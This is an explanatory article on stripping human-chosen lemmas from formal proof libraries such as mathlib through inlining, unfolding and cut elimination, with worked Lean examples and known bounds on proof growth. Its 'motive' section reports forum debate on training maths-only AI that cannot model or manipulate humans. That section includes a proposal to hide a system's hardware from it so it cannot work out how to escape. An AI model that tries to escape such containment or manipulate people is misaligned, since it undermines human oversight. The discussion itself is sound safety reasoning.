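# Removing human-chosen lemmas from formal proofs by cut elimination and inlining

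## What removing lemmas from a proof means, and why it has been proposed

In a formal proof, every step applies one of a small, fixed set of rules, called primitive inferences, so a computer can check the proof. For example, one rule allows the step from "A and B" to A, and another allows the step from A and "if A then B" to B. A proof assistant is a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks them. Lean is one of the most widely used proof assistants, and mathlib is its main library of formal mathematics.

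A lemma is a statement that mathematicians prove once, name and cite whenever it helps, instead of working in primitive inferences alone. Logicians have known since the 1930s that a mechanical procedure called cut elimination can turn any proof in first-order logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not", "if", "for all" and "there exists") into a proof of the same statement without lemmas.

Some people who worry about AI safety would like a mathematical AI that learns little about humans from its training. Cut elimination seem to offer a way to build one, by removing the human-chosen lemmas from a library such as mathlib so that the AI can train on what remains. Whether this could work depends on how much those lemmas help and whether anything else could replace them as efficiently. A prover might need lemmas without needing the ones humans chose, and evidence that it needs lemmas is easy to mistake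 for evidence that it needs the human-chosen ones.

### Lemmas and the cut rule

Here is a complete example in Lean. P and Q stand for any two statements, and P ∧ Q means "P and Q".

```lean
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P :=
  And.intro h.2 h.1

theorem swap_back (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : P ∧ Q :=
  swap Q P (swap P Q h)
```

The entry `swap` takes a proof `h` of P ∧ Q and joins its two halves in the opposite order, `h.2` and then `h.1`, using `And.intro`, the primitive inference that builds an "and". The entry `swap_back` uses `swap` twice as a lemma to prove the trivial fact that P ∧ Q follows from P ∧ Q. Its proof passes through Q ∧ P, which does not appear in the statement being proved.

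The expression after each `:=` is a proof term, the complete object that Lean's kernel (its small, trusted checking program) verifies. People usually write tactics instead, which are short commands that generate the term. One tactic can produce a very long term, so anyone describing the "length" of a Lean proof has to specify whether they mean the tactics or the term. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compares AI-written with human-written mathematics and measures the terms.

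Logicians describe the use of a lemma with the cut rule. In the notation of the sequent calculus, which Gerhard Gentzen devised in the 1930s, Γ ⊢ C means that C follows from the assumptions Γ. The rule is

$$\frac{\Gamma \vdash A \qquad \Gamma, A \vdash C}{\Gamma \vdash C}$$

The proof of the lemma A is on the upper left, and the argument that relies on A is on the upper right. The conclusion below the line no longer contains A, which is called the cut formula. In `swap_back`, Γ is P ∧ Q, the cut formula A is Q ∧ P, and C is P ∧ Q again.

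Every other logical rule in Gentzen's system builds its conclusion from the formulas in its premises. Someone working backwards from the goal can therefore find the formulas for the previous step in the current one, apart from choosing which instance to take. In the cut rule, however, A can be any formula, so somebody has to think of it. This is where human invention enters a proof, at least from a logical point of view. Cuts can also be smaller than library lemmas. Lean's `have` command lets an author state and prove an intermediate claim in the middle of a proof, which is also a cut even though the claim gets no library entry of its own.

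### Inlining, unfolding and cut elimination

"Removing the lemmas" can mean several different things. The crudest is inlining, which replaces each reference to a lemma by a copy of the lemma's proof and stops there. Inlining `swap` in the example gives

```lean
(fun k : Q ∧ P => And.intro k.2 k.1)
  ((fun k : P ∧ Q => And.intro k.2 k.1) h)
```

The name `swap` is gone, but the detour remains because the inner function still produces a proof of Q ∧ P and the outer function still consumes it. Anyone who works out the term's types can read off the lemma's statement, now in two places.

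Cut elimination continues from here and simplifies. Handing each function its argument gives

```lean
And.intro (And.intro h.2 h.1).2 (And.intro h.2 h.1).1
```

This term builds a pair and at once takes it apart, and it does so twice over. The second half of the pair made from `h.2` and `h.1` is just `h.1`, and the first half is `h.2`, so the whole thing shrinks to

```lean
And.intro h.1 h.2
```

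Now Q ∧ P has really disappeared. The proof is cut-free, so every formula in it is a part of the final statement or an instance of such a part. (If a proof uses axioms, as in set theory, those axioms count as part of the final statement.) The cut-free proof is also shorter than the inlined one, because the lemma was a pure detour. But when a proof applies a lemma to many different cases, removing the lemma requires a separate worked-out copy of its proof for each case.

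Unfolding a definition means replacing the defined word with its definition wherever it occurs. In mathlib, a number n is `Even` when n = r + r for some r. Unfolding `Even` turns the lemma that the sum of two even numbers is even into the statement that if m = r + r for some r, and n = s + s for some s, then m + n = t + t for some t. The lemma is still there and other proofs still cite it, but its statement no longer uses the word `Even`. Conversely, someone could inline every lemma in a library without unfolding `Even` anywhere.

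Inlining theorems, unfolding definitions and eliminating cuts are particularly easy to confuse in Lean. The kernel stores definitions and theorems in much the same form, as a name with a type and a body, so a program that expands every name it meets will inline and unfold in one pass. It will not eliminate any cuts unless someone has also told it to simplify. The proofs in a library that has been expanded "down to primitives" may therefore still contain the intermediate statements.

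### Trees, DAGs and the doubling example

The size of an expanded proof depends on how it is stored. A proof tree contains a separate copy of a subproof for each use. A proof DAG (directed acyclic graph) stores each distinct subproof once, with a pointer to it from each place it is used.

The difference can be enormous. Start with a one-step fact L₀ and add n lemmas, L₁ to Lₙ, each of which uses its predecessor twice and contributes one step of its own. As a library this takes n + 1 steps. Now inline everything. L₁ contains two copies of L₀, L₂ contains two copies of L₁ and hence four of L₀, and Lₙ contains 2ⁿ. The total size S of the tree obeys

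$$S(0) = 1, \qquad S(n) = 2\,S(n-1) + 1, \qquad \text{so} \quad S(n) = 2^{n+1} - 1.$$

| n | Steps with lemmas | Copies of L₀ after inlining | Steps in the inlined tree | Steps in the inlined DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 2,047 | 11 |
| 300 | 301 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ | about 4 × 10⁹⁰ | 301 |

The expansion is inconvenient for n = 10, and for n = 300 the tree has more steps than the estimated 10⁸⁰ or so atoms in the observable universe. Expanding definitions can cause the same kind of growth. Set theorists usually code the ordered pair (a, b) as the set {{a}, {a, b}}, which mentions a twice, so each time a pair becomes the first member of another pair, the number of copies of the innermost object doubles.

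Storing the expanded proof as a DAG avoids the growth, as the last column of the table shows, but the shared nodes are still lemmas without names. A node with two pointers into it is a fact that the proof establishes once and uses twice. If the purpose was to hide from a learner which facts humans found worth reusing, the DAG still shows them, along with any repetitions that arose by accident.

Storing a proof as a DAG, which merges identical parts, does not always keep it small after cut elimination. Let Lₖ be the statement that, for every number x, if x has some property P then so does x + 2ᵏ. L₀ is then the assumption that P passes from each number to the next. Applying Lₖ at x and again at x + 2ᵏ proves Lₖ₊₁, so n such lemmas give a short proof that P(0) implies P(2ⁿ). Inlining alone produces identical copies of general arguments, which a DAG can merge. Cut elimination also substitutes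 the actual numbers, producing a chain in which P(0) gives P(1), P(1) gives P(2), and so on up to P(2ⁿ). The 2ⁿ steps prove different statements, so a DAG cannot merge them, and the chain needs every one. With n = 10, that means 1,024 steps. Theorems describe much worse cases, where the proof grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

### The motive

People on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many people concerned about AI risk write, regularly say they want an AI that knows mathematics and little else. In the comments on *OpenAI solves some formal math olympiad problems*, one reader asked OpenAI to stop such work. Another replied that, from a safety point of view, this was some of the best research on making AI more capable, and cited "STEM AI" and "Thoughts on Human Models", earlier writings in favour of powerful systems that do not model people. Their reasoning is that a system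 that cannot predict people will have trouble manipulating them. A sceptic in the same thread brought up the Curry–Howard correspondence, the discovery that proofs and computer programs are the same kind of object. If that comparison is right, a system that becomes good at proving may also become good at programming.

A longer exchange took place in the comments on Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, a post about making humans smarter. One side argued that an agent that only thinks about mathematics will not take over the real world, and need not even know that the real world exists, since nobody can deduce this from first principles. A commenter who agreed suggested keeping the system in a censored environment and carefully hiding the machinery it ran on. Even a superhuman mathematician would then have too few clues about physics to work out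 how to escape, whereas a system that specialised in human biology might well manage it. Someone asked why the system should be given any data at all, and whether MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games through self-play, would derive the physical world from the Peano axioms, the basic axioms for the natural numbers.

The objections in that thread were practical. Nobody knows how to secure a computer against human attackers, and even less against something superhuman already running on it. Developers will also insist on connecting to the machine to check on their expensive training run. People would have to talk to the system, and to understand its proofs they would need much more than yes-or-no answers. The last objection was that it was unclear how a superhuman proof assistant would save the world. The commenter who favoured censored data conceded this point and claimed only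 that such a system could be pushed to a higher level of mathematical skill with relative safety.

The same commenter suggested that mathematics plus programming would be a harder but probably still workable training set, provided that somebody first "dehumanized" the code by removing variable names and other details that carry clues about the physical universe. This would leave the structure of the code and the proofs as humans made it.

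The other exchange is about capability and involves taking away much more. In the comments on Benson-Tilsen's *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, readers asked what an AI would have to do to change the author's mind about how soon general AI will arrive. Benson-Tilsen gave a short list, beginning with an AI that comes up, on its own, with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians. A commenter then proposed a more precise test. A system should solve more than 95% of the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for school students, without having seen any human proofs, problems or libraries beforehand. It would get the problems in bare ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.

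The commenter's point of comparison was AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that proves olympiad problems in Lean. A reader in the thread on *AI achieves silver medal standard* observed that AlphaProof's initial training used formalized human proofs, whereas AlphaZero learned chess and Go with no human games. The ZFC test would forbid the pretrained language model, the curriculum of human problems, the library, and any computer-generated data that "uses human mathematical ideas" beyond those in the axioms.

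Both participants said that success would be "crazy" to see. Benson-Tilsen's reason was that it would probably require the machine to invent interesting concepts. In Benson-Tilsen's view, AI systems do impressive things in the "highly algebraic" parts of mathematics, where the concepts already exist and the work is to manipulate them, but it is harder to create new concepts and then build further ones from them. Benson-Tilsen could not say how much of this concept-building any particular problem demands. Benson-Tilsen was also much less sure that a score of 25%, rather than 95%, would be surprising, and would defer to someone with a sense of how long the full proofs are and how canonical the necessary lemmas are.

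A machine without human data loses little when lemmas are removed if the problems more or less dictate them, since it can find the same ones itself, but it loses a great deal if the lemmas depend on centuries of accumulated taste. The participants could not settle this question even for a tiny case. The commenter suggested Cantor's theorem, which states that no function from a set to its subsets reaches every subset, and thought that a proof from the ZFC axioms alone would still be astonishing. Benson-Tilsen was much less confident. That doubt is reasonable because the usual proof needs only one idea, the set of all elements that do not belong to the subset assigned to them, and almost nothing remains to be done after that.

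The commenter also guessed that more than a fifth of the forum's readers who expected general AI within two or three years might disagree, and think the test could be passed during 2025 if the laboratories aimed for it. These readers might reason that AlphaProof already relied mostly on search and reinforcement learning, and that AlphaZero and AlphaGeometry had not needed human examples in their own domains. This forum argument was a prediction, so it can't show how later provers trained from axioms alone have performed.

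Neither exchange mentions cut elimination. It would fall between them, since it keeps the theorems that humans proved, and proofs of them, but removes the lemmas humans used to reach them. The idea exists only informally for now. Nobody appears to have published a plan for cleaning a formal library this way that includes a procedure, an estimate of the resources needed and a test of what the cleaning achieves.

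### Where human choice enters a formal library

Any such plan would have to face the fact that lemmas are only one of the places where people leave their mark.

| Human choice | Inlining | Unfolding | Cut elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Removes names of lemmas | Removes names of definitions | Removes names of lemmas |
| Definitions | Leaves them | Replaces them by primitives | Removes those that occur only in intermediate statements |
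| Lemma statements | Keeps them as unnamed steps | Keeps them in longer wording | Removes them |
| Choice of theorems | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Proof style | Little effect | Little effect | Removes detours, keeps much of the rest |

Names are the easy part to remove, because a script can replace every name in a library with a number and the proofs still check.

Definitions are harder to remove than lemmas. An author can define a group by requiring a left inverse, a right inverse or both, and with suitable companion axioms each version describes the same structures, so the author is free to choose the wording. Having a concept of "group" at all is a more fundamental choice. Unfolding the definition only partly removes that concept, because the same block of symbols then recurs thousands of times, and a learner that looks for repeated patterns could find it again. Cut elimination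 cannot remove a definition that occurs in the final theorem.

A system can contain human definitions even if it has no human proofs. AlphaGeometry, DeepMind's olympiad geometry program, trained from scratch on synthetic data, without human demonstrations. But according to a discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, its deduction engine reads its definitions and rules from two text files, which already include concepts such as midpoint, collinear and tangent. The commenter who proposed the ZFC test would have allowed this kind of data generation provided that the engine supplied very little human mathematics, which would presumably rule out including midpoints and tangents.

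Proof style is visible even in the terms that the kernel checks. Aryal compared the mix of steps in 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics with the mix in mathlib. The gap between them was 5.8 times the gap between randomly chosen parts of mathlib and the rest of that library. With the output of automated tactics collapsed, the ratio was still 3.4 to 3.9. The comparison does not control for subject matter, which may explain some of the gap, but it still suggests that a proof's author, human or AI, leaves traces that renaming would not erase. Cut elimination would alter some of these traces but keep others, because the particular numbers and objects that a cut-free proof uses as its examples come, by substitution, from the ones that the original author supplied.

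Removing lemmas leaves the human choice of theorems in place. Mathlib contains a development of the cross product, an operation on vectors in three-dimensional space, and mathematicians who lived in nine dimensions would probably not have given it the same prominence. Benson-Tilsen met a similar difficulty in physics. An earlier comment had proposed training a language model on text scrubbed of all mention of angular momentum, to see whether the model could still learn to reason about it. Another reader expected a good reasoning model to notice that the same cross product of position and momentum recurs across problems. Benson-Tilsen later called the example confused, because it was unclear whether the scrubbing should also delete the cross product. Physicists had worked on angular momentum in detail well before anyone made the cross product explicit, and Benson-Tilsen concluded that most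 concepts are "smeared out in intellectual history" in this way.

Lemmas are easier to trace in formal libraries, because Lean records exactly which entries each proof depends on. But Lean's kernel does not distinguish lemmas from theorems, and most results in mathlib are both, the goal of one proof and a step in another. If someone eliminated the cuts from every entry and trained a learner on all of them, each human lemma would still be in the training data as the conclusion of its own cut-free proof. To avoid this, they would have to keep only the "real" theorems, and choosing those again requires human judgement.

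## How cut elimination works and how much it can enlarge a proof

The size of a library's cut-free proofs would depend on how cut elimination produces them. Gentzen published the procedure in 1934–35, with a proof that it succeeds for every first-order proof. He called this result the *Hauptsatz*, or main theorem.

Gentzen worked in the aftermath of Hilbert's programme. David Hilbert had hoped to show that the infinite and abstract methods of modern mathematics would never lead to a contradiction, and that elementary arguments could in principle replace them whenever the conclusion was elementary. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 ended the programme in its strongest form. In *Making proofs without Modus Ponens*, Carbone and Semmes present cut elimination as a positive counterpart to Gödel's theorems, because it converts indirect proofs into direct ones and helps to define "elementary",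 a term Hilbert had left vague.

### The subformula property

A cut-free proof is direct because it contains only parts of the final statement and instances of those parts. Logicians call this the subformula property. It holds because, as Pudlak observed in *The Lengths of Proofs* (1998), cut is the only rule that drops any structure from its premises other than terms (expressions such as x + 1 that stand for objects).

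The consistency of logic follows almost immediately from cut elimination. If both A and not-A were provable, a cut would combine the two proofs into a proof of the empty sequent, which has nothing on either side of the ⊢. Gentzen's procedure would then produce a cut-free proof of the empty sequent. But every rule other than cut leaves at least one formula in its conclusion, so no such proof exists. Proving that arithmetic is consistent takes much more work because of induction.

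The subformula property also matters for proof search. Computer provers typically look for cut-free proofs because the search space is considerably smaller, as Hetzl, Leitsch and colleagues explained in *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (2014). In propositional logic, which has "and", "or", "not" and "if" but no "for all" or "there exists", the goal determines every formula that can occur in a cut-free proof. This is no longer true with quantifiers, because P(t) counts as a subformula of "there exists x with P(x)" for any term t, including terms much larger than any in the goal. Carbone and Semmes point out that if the goal did determine every formula, an algorithm could decide which first-order statements are provable, and no such algorithm exists.

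### The rules

A sequent may have several formulas on the right as well as the left, and Γ ⊢ Δ means that if everything in Γ holds, then at least one formula in Δ does. One formula on the right is enough for the examples here. Proofs start from axioms of the form A ⊢ A, and each connective has one rule for proving it and one for using it:

$$\frac{\Gamma_1 \vdash A \qquad \Gamma_2 \vdash B}{\Gamma_1, \Gamma_2 \vdash A \wedge B} \qquad\qquad \frac{\Gamma, A, B \vdash C}{\Gamma, A \wedge B \vdash C}$$

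$$\frac{\Gamma, A \vdash B}{\Gamma \vdash A \to B} \qquad\qquad \frac{\Gamma_1 \vdash A \qquad \Gamma_2, B \vdash C}{\Gamma_1, \Gamma_2, A \to B \vdash C}$$

$$\frac{\Gamma \vdash A(b)}{\Gamma \vdash \forall x\, A(x)} \qquad\qquad \frac{\Gamma, A(t) \vdash C}{\Gamma, \forall x\, A(x) \vdash C}$$

In the last row, b is a fresh variable and Γ contains no assumptions about it, so a proof for b holds for any value. The prover chooses the term t. Like the rules above, the cut rule can combine the assumptions of its two premises.

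The remaining rules are bookkeeping. One of them, weakening, adds an assumption that the proof never uses. Another, contraction, merges two copies of an assumption:

$$\frac{\Gamma, A, A \vdash C}{\Gamma, A \vdash C}$$

Contraction lets a proof establish A once and use it twice, and it causes nearly all the growth in proof size during cut elimination.

### Removing a cut

What the procedure does with a cut depends on the last inference in each of the two proofs above it.

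If one of the two proofs joined by a cut is just the axiom A ⊢ A, the other already has the cut's conclusion, so the procedure keeps that proof and removes the cut.

If the last inference on one side does not act on the cut formula, the procedure applies the cut before that inference instead of after it. This moves the cut one step up the proof.

If the last inference is a contraction of the cut formula, something has to be copied. Here is an example from Carbone and Semmes in which A is a lemma with two uses, one in proving B and one in proving C:

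$$\frac{\Gamma \vdash A \qquad \dfrac{\dfrac{A \vdash B \qquad A \vdash C}{A, A \vdash B \wedge C}}{A \vdash B \wedge C}}{\Gamma \vdash B \wedge C}$$

Moving the cut above the contraction gives

$$\frac{\dfrac{\dfrac{\Gamma \vdash A \quad A \vdash B}{\Gamma \vdash B} \qquad \dfrac{\Gamma \vdash A \quad A \vdash C}{\Gamma \vdash C}}{\Gamma, \Gamma \vdash B \wedge C}}{\Gamma \vdash B \wedge C}$$

The proof now has two cuts instead of one, and the whole proof of Γ ⊢ A appears twice. Classical logic also allows contractions on the right of the ⊢. In that case, the procedure copies the argument that uses the lemma, rather than the lemma's own proof.

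Eventually the cut reaches the place where both sides have just built the cut formula. The procedure then replaces it with cuts on the formula's parts. Suppose the lemma is A ∧ B. Its proof ends by joining a proof of A to a proof of B, and the other side uses A ∧ B by assuming A and B separately. So two smaller cuts will do:

$$\frac{\Gamma_2 \vdash B \qquad \dfrac{\Gamma_1 \vdash A \qquad \Gamma, A, B \vdash C}{\Gamma_1, \Gamma, B \vdash C}}{\Gamma_1, \Gamma_2, \Gamma \vdash C}$$

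This step copies no part of the proof. The cut on B could also have come first, and Carbone and Semmes stress that in general there is no canonical way to eliminate cuts. A cut on an implication A → B similarly splits into a cut on A and a cut on B.

For a general lemma, ∀x A(x), the lemma's proof ends with a proof of A(b) for a fresh variable b, and the other side of the cut uses some instance A(t). The procedure replaces b with t throughout the lemma's proof to get a proof of A(t), then cuts on A(t). If the argument uses the lemma at k different terms, contractions have merged the k uses, so the procedure makes k copies of the lemma's proof and substitutes a different term in each, which gives proofs of the same shape for k different statements.

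### Why the procedure stops

Some of these steps increase the number of cuts, so it isn't obvious that the process ever finishes. Carbone and Semmes warn that it can go on forever if someone applies the steps in a bad order.

Cut elimination is guaranteed to end if it always works on a cut that has no other cuts above it. The proof of this uses two measures: the complexity of the cut formula, meaning how deeply its connectives and quantifiers are nested, and the combined height of the two proofs above the cut. Splitting a formula into its parts lowers the complexity, although the proofs above may get taller. Moving a cut upward lowers the height and leaves the complexity unchanged. If cuts are ranked by complexity first, with height used only to break ties, each step replaces a cut with cuts of lower rank, perhaps many of them, and this cannot continue indefinitely. The argument is an induction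 on the complexity of the formula and, within that, on the height of the proof.

Contraction causes a difficulty because the two cuts that replace the old one generally sit one below the other, and the lower cut may have a taller proof above it than the old cut had. Gentzen avoided this by using a more general inference, called mix, that removes all copies of a formula at once.

### The P(2ⁿ) example in full

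The lemmas that lead from P(0) to P(2ⁿ), already met in the comparison of trees and DAGs, show all of this at work, and Hetzl and colleagues use them to motivate their paper. In symbols, they are

$$L_i:\quad \forall x\,\bigl(P(x) \to P(x + 2^i)\bigr) \qquad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n.$$

L₀, which has the same form with i = 0, is an assumption along with P(0). The expression x + 2ⁱ is shorthand for the successor symbol ("plus one") applied 2ⁱ times to x, so the proof needs no facts about addition. Each lemma follows from the one before it by the same short argument:

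1. From axioms, P(b) and P(b) → P(b + 2ⁱ) give P(b + 2ⁱ).
2. Adding P(b + 2ⁱ) → P(b + 2ⁱ⁺¹) gives P(b + 2ⁱ⁺¹).
3. The two implications are instances of Lᵢ, at b and at b + 2ⁱ, so two uses of the "for all" rule replace them with Lᵢ, Lᵢ.
4. A contraction merges the two copies of Lᵢ.
5. The proof now has the form Lᵢ, P(b) ⊢ P(b + 2ⁱ⁺¹). The rule for proving an implication and the rule for proving "for all" turn it into Lᵢ ⊢ Lᵢ₊₁.

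That takes six inferences, not counting contractions. The n lemmas therefore take 6n inferences, chaining them together takes n cuts, and applying Lₙ at 0 takes two more inferences, so the total is 7n + 2.

For n = 2, the goal is P(4), and we eliminate L₂ first. The final argument uses L₂ only at x = 0, so the procedure substitutes 0 for b in the proof of L₂ and cuts on P(0) → P(4). That cut splits into cuts on P(0) and P(4), which both vanish because each has an axiom on one side. The resulting proof derives P(4) from P(0) using L₁ at 0 and at 2.

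Because L₁ now has two uses, its proof gets copied. In one copy b becomes 0, and that copy uses L₀ at 0 and 1. In the other b becomes 2, and that copy uses L₀ at 2 and 3. Splitting the cuts and discarding the trivial ones leaves a chain of four steps. In Lean's notation, if `p` is the proof of P(0) and `h` is the assumption L₀, the result is

```lean
h 3 (h 2 (h 1 (h 0 p)))
```

For larger n, removing Lₙ leaves two uses of Lₙ₋₁, removing Lₙ₋₁ leaves four uses of Lₙ₋₂, and so on until 2ⁿ uses of L₀ remain. Each use takes two inferences, one to choose the instance and one to apply the implication.

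| n | Goal | Inferences with lemmas | Inferences without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | P(4) | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | P(8) | 23 | 16 |
| 4 | P(16) | 30 | 32 |
| 10 | P(1,024) | 72 | 2,048 |
| 20 | P(1,048,576) | 142 | 2,097,152 |

The lemmas shorten the proof only when n is at least 4. For n = 10, the cut-free proof is about 28 times as long as the proof with lemmas.

No cleverer procedure could do better, because every cut-free proof of P(2ⁿ) contains all 2ⁿ instances of L₀, one for each number below 2ⁿ. Such a proof can use L₀ only at particular numbers. Suppose it never used L₀ at some number k below 2ⁿ, and let P be true of 0, 1, …, k and false of every larger number. Then P(0) is true, and so is every instance of L₀ that the proof uses, because the only false instance is the one at k. But P(2ⁿ) is false, so the proof would derive a false conclusion from true assumptions, which is impossible. This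 argument doesn't apply to a proof with lemmas, because that proof applies L₀ to a variable, b, which stands for all numbers at once.

Hetzl and colleagues compare the two proofs to binary and unary notation. Writing 1,024 takes eleven digits in binary and 1,024 strokes in tally marks. The comparison also shows a limit of the example, which saves inferences but not symbols. When numbers are built from the successor symbol, the statement P(2ⁿ) alone contains 2ⁿ of those symbols.

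### The upper bound

In this example the growth is a single exponential. Measuring a proof by its height, the largest number of inferences (ignoring bookkeeping) on any path from the conclusion up to an axiom, helps show how much worse the growth can get. *Corrected Upper Bounds for Free-Cut Elimination* (Beckmann and Buss, 2010) derives the bound in three stages. Beckmann and Buss go directly to all the places where the cut formula enters the proof and make the replacements there, rather than moving the cut upward one inference at a time.

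The first step takes a proof of height h that ends in a cut, where every other cut has a less complex formula, and removes the final cut so that only less complex ones remain. If the cut formula's outermost symbol is a connective, the new height is at most h + 2, because a couple of smaller cuts near the bottom of the proof replace the original. If the outermost symbol is "for all" or "there exists", the height can reach 2h. In the "for all" case, the procedure puts a copy of the lemma's proof on top of every place where the main argument uses an instance of the lemma, so the heights of the two proofs add up.

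Next comes a proof with many cuts of the highest complexity, and the procedure removes them from the top of the proof downward. Let f(i) be the greatest height that can result from a proof of height i. The parts above the last inference have height at most f(i − 1) once they are clean, and the last inference adds 1. If that inference is itself a cut of the highest complexity, removing it at most doubles the total. So

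$$f(0) = 0, \qquad f(i) \le 2\bigl(f(i-1) + 1\bigr), \qquad \text{and hence} \quad f(i) \le 2^{i+1} - 2.$$

The values run at most 0, 2, 6, 14, 30 and so on. Clearing one level of complexity can therefore cost one exponential.

Finally, the procedure has to do this for every level. Write 2ₖ(m) for a tower of k twos with m at the top, so that 2₀(m) = m and 2ₖ₊₁(m) is 2 to the power 2ₖ(m). If the most complex cut formula has d connectives and quantifiers nested inside one another, there are d + 1 levels to clear, counting the cuts on formulas with no connectives at all. The final height is below

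$$2_{d+1}(h + 1).$$

A proof of height H in which each inference has at most two premises contains fewer than 2ᴴ inferences, so the number of inferences may be exponentially larger than the height. For pure logic, Buss (2012), in *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination*, states a slightly lower bound, the best known, of 2_{d+1}(h) on the size of the whole cut-free proof.

These numbers soon become too large to describe anything physical. With a starting height of 10, one level gives a height below 2,048, two levels give a bound with 617 digits, and three give a bound with roughly 10⁶¹⁶ digits. The tower with 1 at the top, written 2ₙ, runs 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536, and its next value has 19,729 digits.

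Since d can be arbitrarily large, no tower of fixed height bounds the growth of every proof. Such growth is called non-elementary, and Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov proved that some proofs do grow this much.

### Which cuts are expensive

The bound is far too loose for the P(2ⁿ) example. Each Lᵢ has an implication inside a "for all", so d = 2 and the formula allows three exponentials for the height, but the true height grows by only one. The gap arises because d counts connectives and quantifiers equally, although the opening stage of the derivation showed that they enlarge the proof by very different amounts.

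Wenhui Zhang separated the effects of connectives and quantifiers in the early 1990s, and *The Role of Quantifier Alternations in Cut Elimination* (Gerhardy, 2003) gives a simpler treatment. In pure logic, removing a connective from a cut adds only 1 to the proof's height, and removing a level of connectives at most doubles it. Removing twenty levels of connectives would therefore multiply the height by at most about a million, whereas two levels of quantifiers can produce a tower of exponentials.

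Removing even a lemma with quantifiers enlarges a proof little if the quantifiers are all of one kind. Each time an argument uses a lemma that begins "for all x, for all y, for all z", it supplies all three values together, so the procedure can remove the three quantifiers together. The lemmas that enlarge a proof most are those whose quantifiers alternate, such as "for every x there is a y". An argument can apply such a lemma to an x, obtain a y, and then apply the lemma again with that y as the next x.

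Carbone and Semmes find this pattern in ordinary mathematics, in the proof of the John–Nirenberg theorem. The theorem says that if a function's average distance from its mean is bounded on every interval, then the function is only rarely very large. The main lemma, due to Alberto Calderón and Antoni Zygmund, applies to an interval on which a function has average size at most 1. It gives a set, covering at least half of the interval, on which the function is at most 2, and it divides the rest into smaller intervals where the average is at most 4. The proof then subtracts the function's mean on each smaller interval and applies the lemma there, repeatedly. Without the cut, the proof would have to repeat the lemma's construction for every interval at every stage, though Carbone and Semmes only sketch how this would look in formal logic.

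Gerhardy's bound counts alternations. If a is the greatest number of alternations in any cut formula, the height after cut elimination is at most

$$2_{a+1}(c \cdot h),$$

where c depends only on the connectives in the cut formulas. The definition of an alternation takes some care, because "and" behaves like "for all" and "or" behaves like "there exists". Gerhardy compares ∀x(∀y P(x, y) ∧ ∀z Q(x, z)) with the same formula with ∨ in place of ∧. The version with ∧ is a single block, and eliminating it costs less than eliminating the version with ∨. An earlier measure by Albert Visser had rated the two the same.

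Buss (2013), in *Cut Elimination In Situ*, removes the dependence on connectives. He first rewrites the proof to move all the quantifiers in each cut formula to the front, then eliminates them one block at a time. Eliminating the outermost block from a proof with s inferences gives a proof of size at most s × 1.32ˢ. The final proof has size at most 2_{a+O(1)}(s), where a now counts only quantifier alternations and O(1) is a fixed number of extra levels in the tower. In the P(2ⁿ) example, every lemma has one quantifier, so the tower's height stays small and does not grow with n. Hetzl and colleagues conclude that lemmas without alternating quantifiers can shorten a proof exponentially, but that greater compression requires alternation.

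Another limit on the growth may matter more for a real library. Gerhardy shows that eliminating a cut enlarges the proof only if contractions have merged several copies of the cut formula. Otherwise the procedure just rearranges the proof. Removing a lemma that the proof uses only once therefore adds almost nothing to its size, and the tower's height depends only on lemmas with alternating quantifiers that the proof uses repeatedly.

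The upper and lower bounds are close but not equal. In *Complexity Bounds for Cut Elimination*, Weiser (2024) combines Buss's method for quantifiers with a separate treatment of quantifier-free cuts, and reports that the resulting upper bound is still somewhat above the known lower bound.

### Proofs without quantifiers

In propositional logic the worst case is a single exponential, because a cut-free proof can be built from the statement alone. The construction works backwards from the statement, breaking up one connective at each step and keeping the other formulas in every branch. If the statement contains m connectives, they run out after at most m steps along any branch. Each step creates at most two branches, so the proof has fewer than 2ᵐ inferences. Some statements do need exponentially many inferences in any cut-free proof.

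Storing the proof as a DAG helps here as well. Buss shows that stripping the outermost layer of "or"s, or of "and"s, from every cut in a propositional proof at most doubles the number of lines if the new proof may be a DAG. The copies the procedure makes in this case are identical, so the DAG can merge them. With quantifiers, each round can enlarge the proof exponentially.

### Axioms and induction

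These bounds are for logic alone, but mathematicians also use axioms. One way to handle axioms is to list them among the assumptions on the left of the ⊢, as we did with L₀ in the P(2ⁿ) example. Gentzen's theorem then applies unchanged.

Beckmann and Buss instead treat axioms as extra rules. Some cuts then have to stay, because a formula that comes directly from an axiom may have no parts for the procedure to work on. They show how to remove all the other cuts within essentially the same tower, correcting an earlier version of the bound after William Scott found a mistake in its proof. All the cuts can be removed if the axioms involve only formulas without connectives or quantifiers and already include everything that cuts between them could produce.

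Induction is a harder case. With induction on P available, P(0) and L₀ give ∀x P(x) in a few steps, and P(2ⁿ) then follows for any n. Unrolling the induction to prove P(2ⁿ) for a particular n brings back the chain of 2ⁿ steps. For the general statement ∀x P(x), the unrolling never ends, and Carbone and Semmes note that cut elimination in arithmetic can turn a finite proof into an infinite one. Lean has induction built in, and its lemmas can quantify over functions and sets as well as numbers, so the first-order bounds do not carry over directly to mathlib.

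## Theorems showing that some proofs must grow enormously without lemmas

Gentzen's procedure can turn a short proof into an enormously long one, but the same theorem might have a short cut-free proof that the procedure does not find. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov each proved that some theorems with short proofs have no short cut-free proof.

Orevkov (1979), in *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination*, measured a proof's length by the number of sequents in it. For each number k, he gave a formula Cₖ whose shortest proof with cuts grows at most in proportion to k, while no tower of exponentials in k of fixed height bounds the length of its shortest proof without cuts. For k = 6, a proof with cuts needs only 253 sequents. Resolution, a method used by many computer provers that works without quantified lemmas, needs at least 10¹⁹²⁰⁰ clauses (lists of simple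 statements joined by "or") for the same formula.

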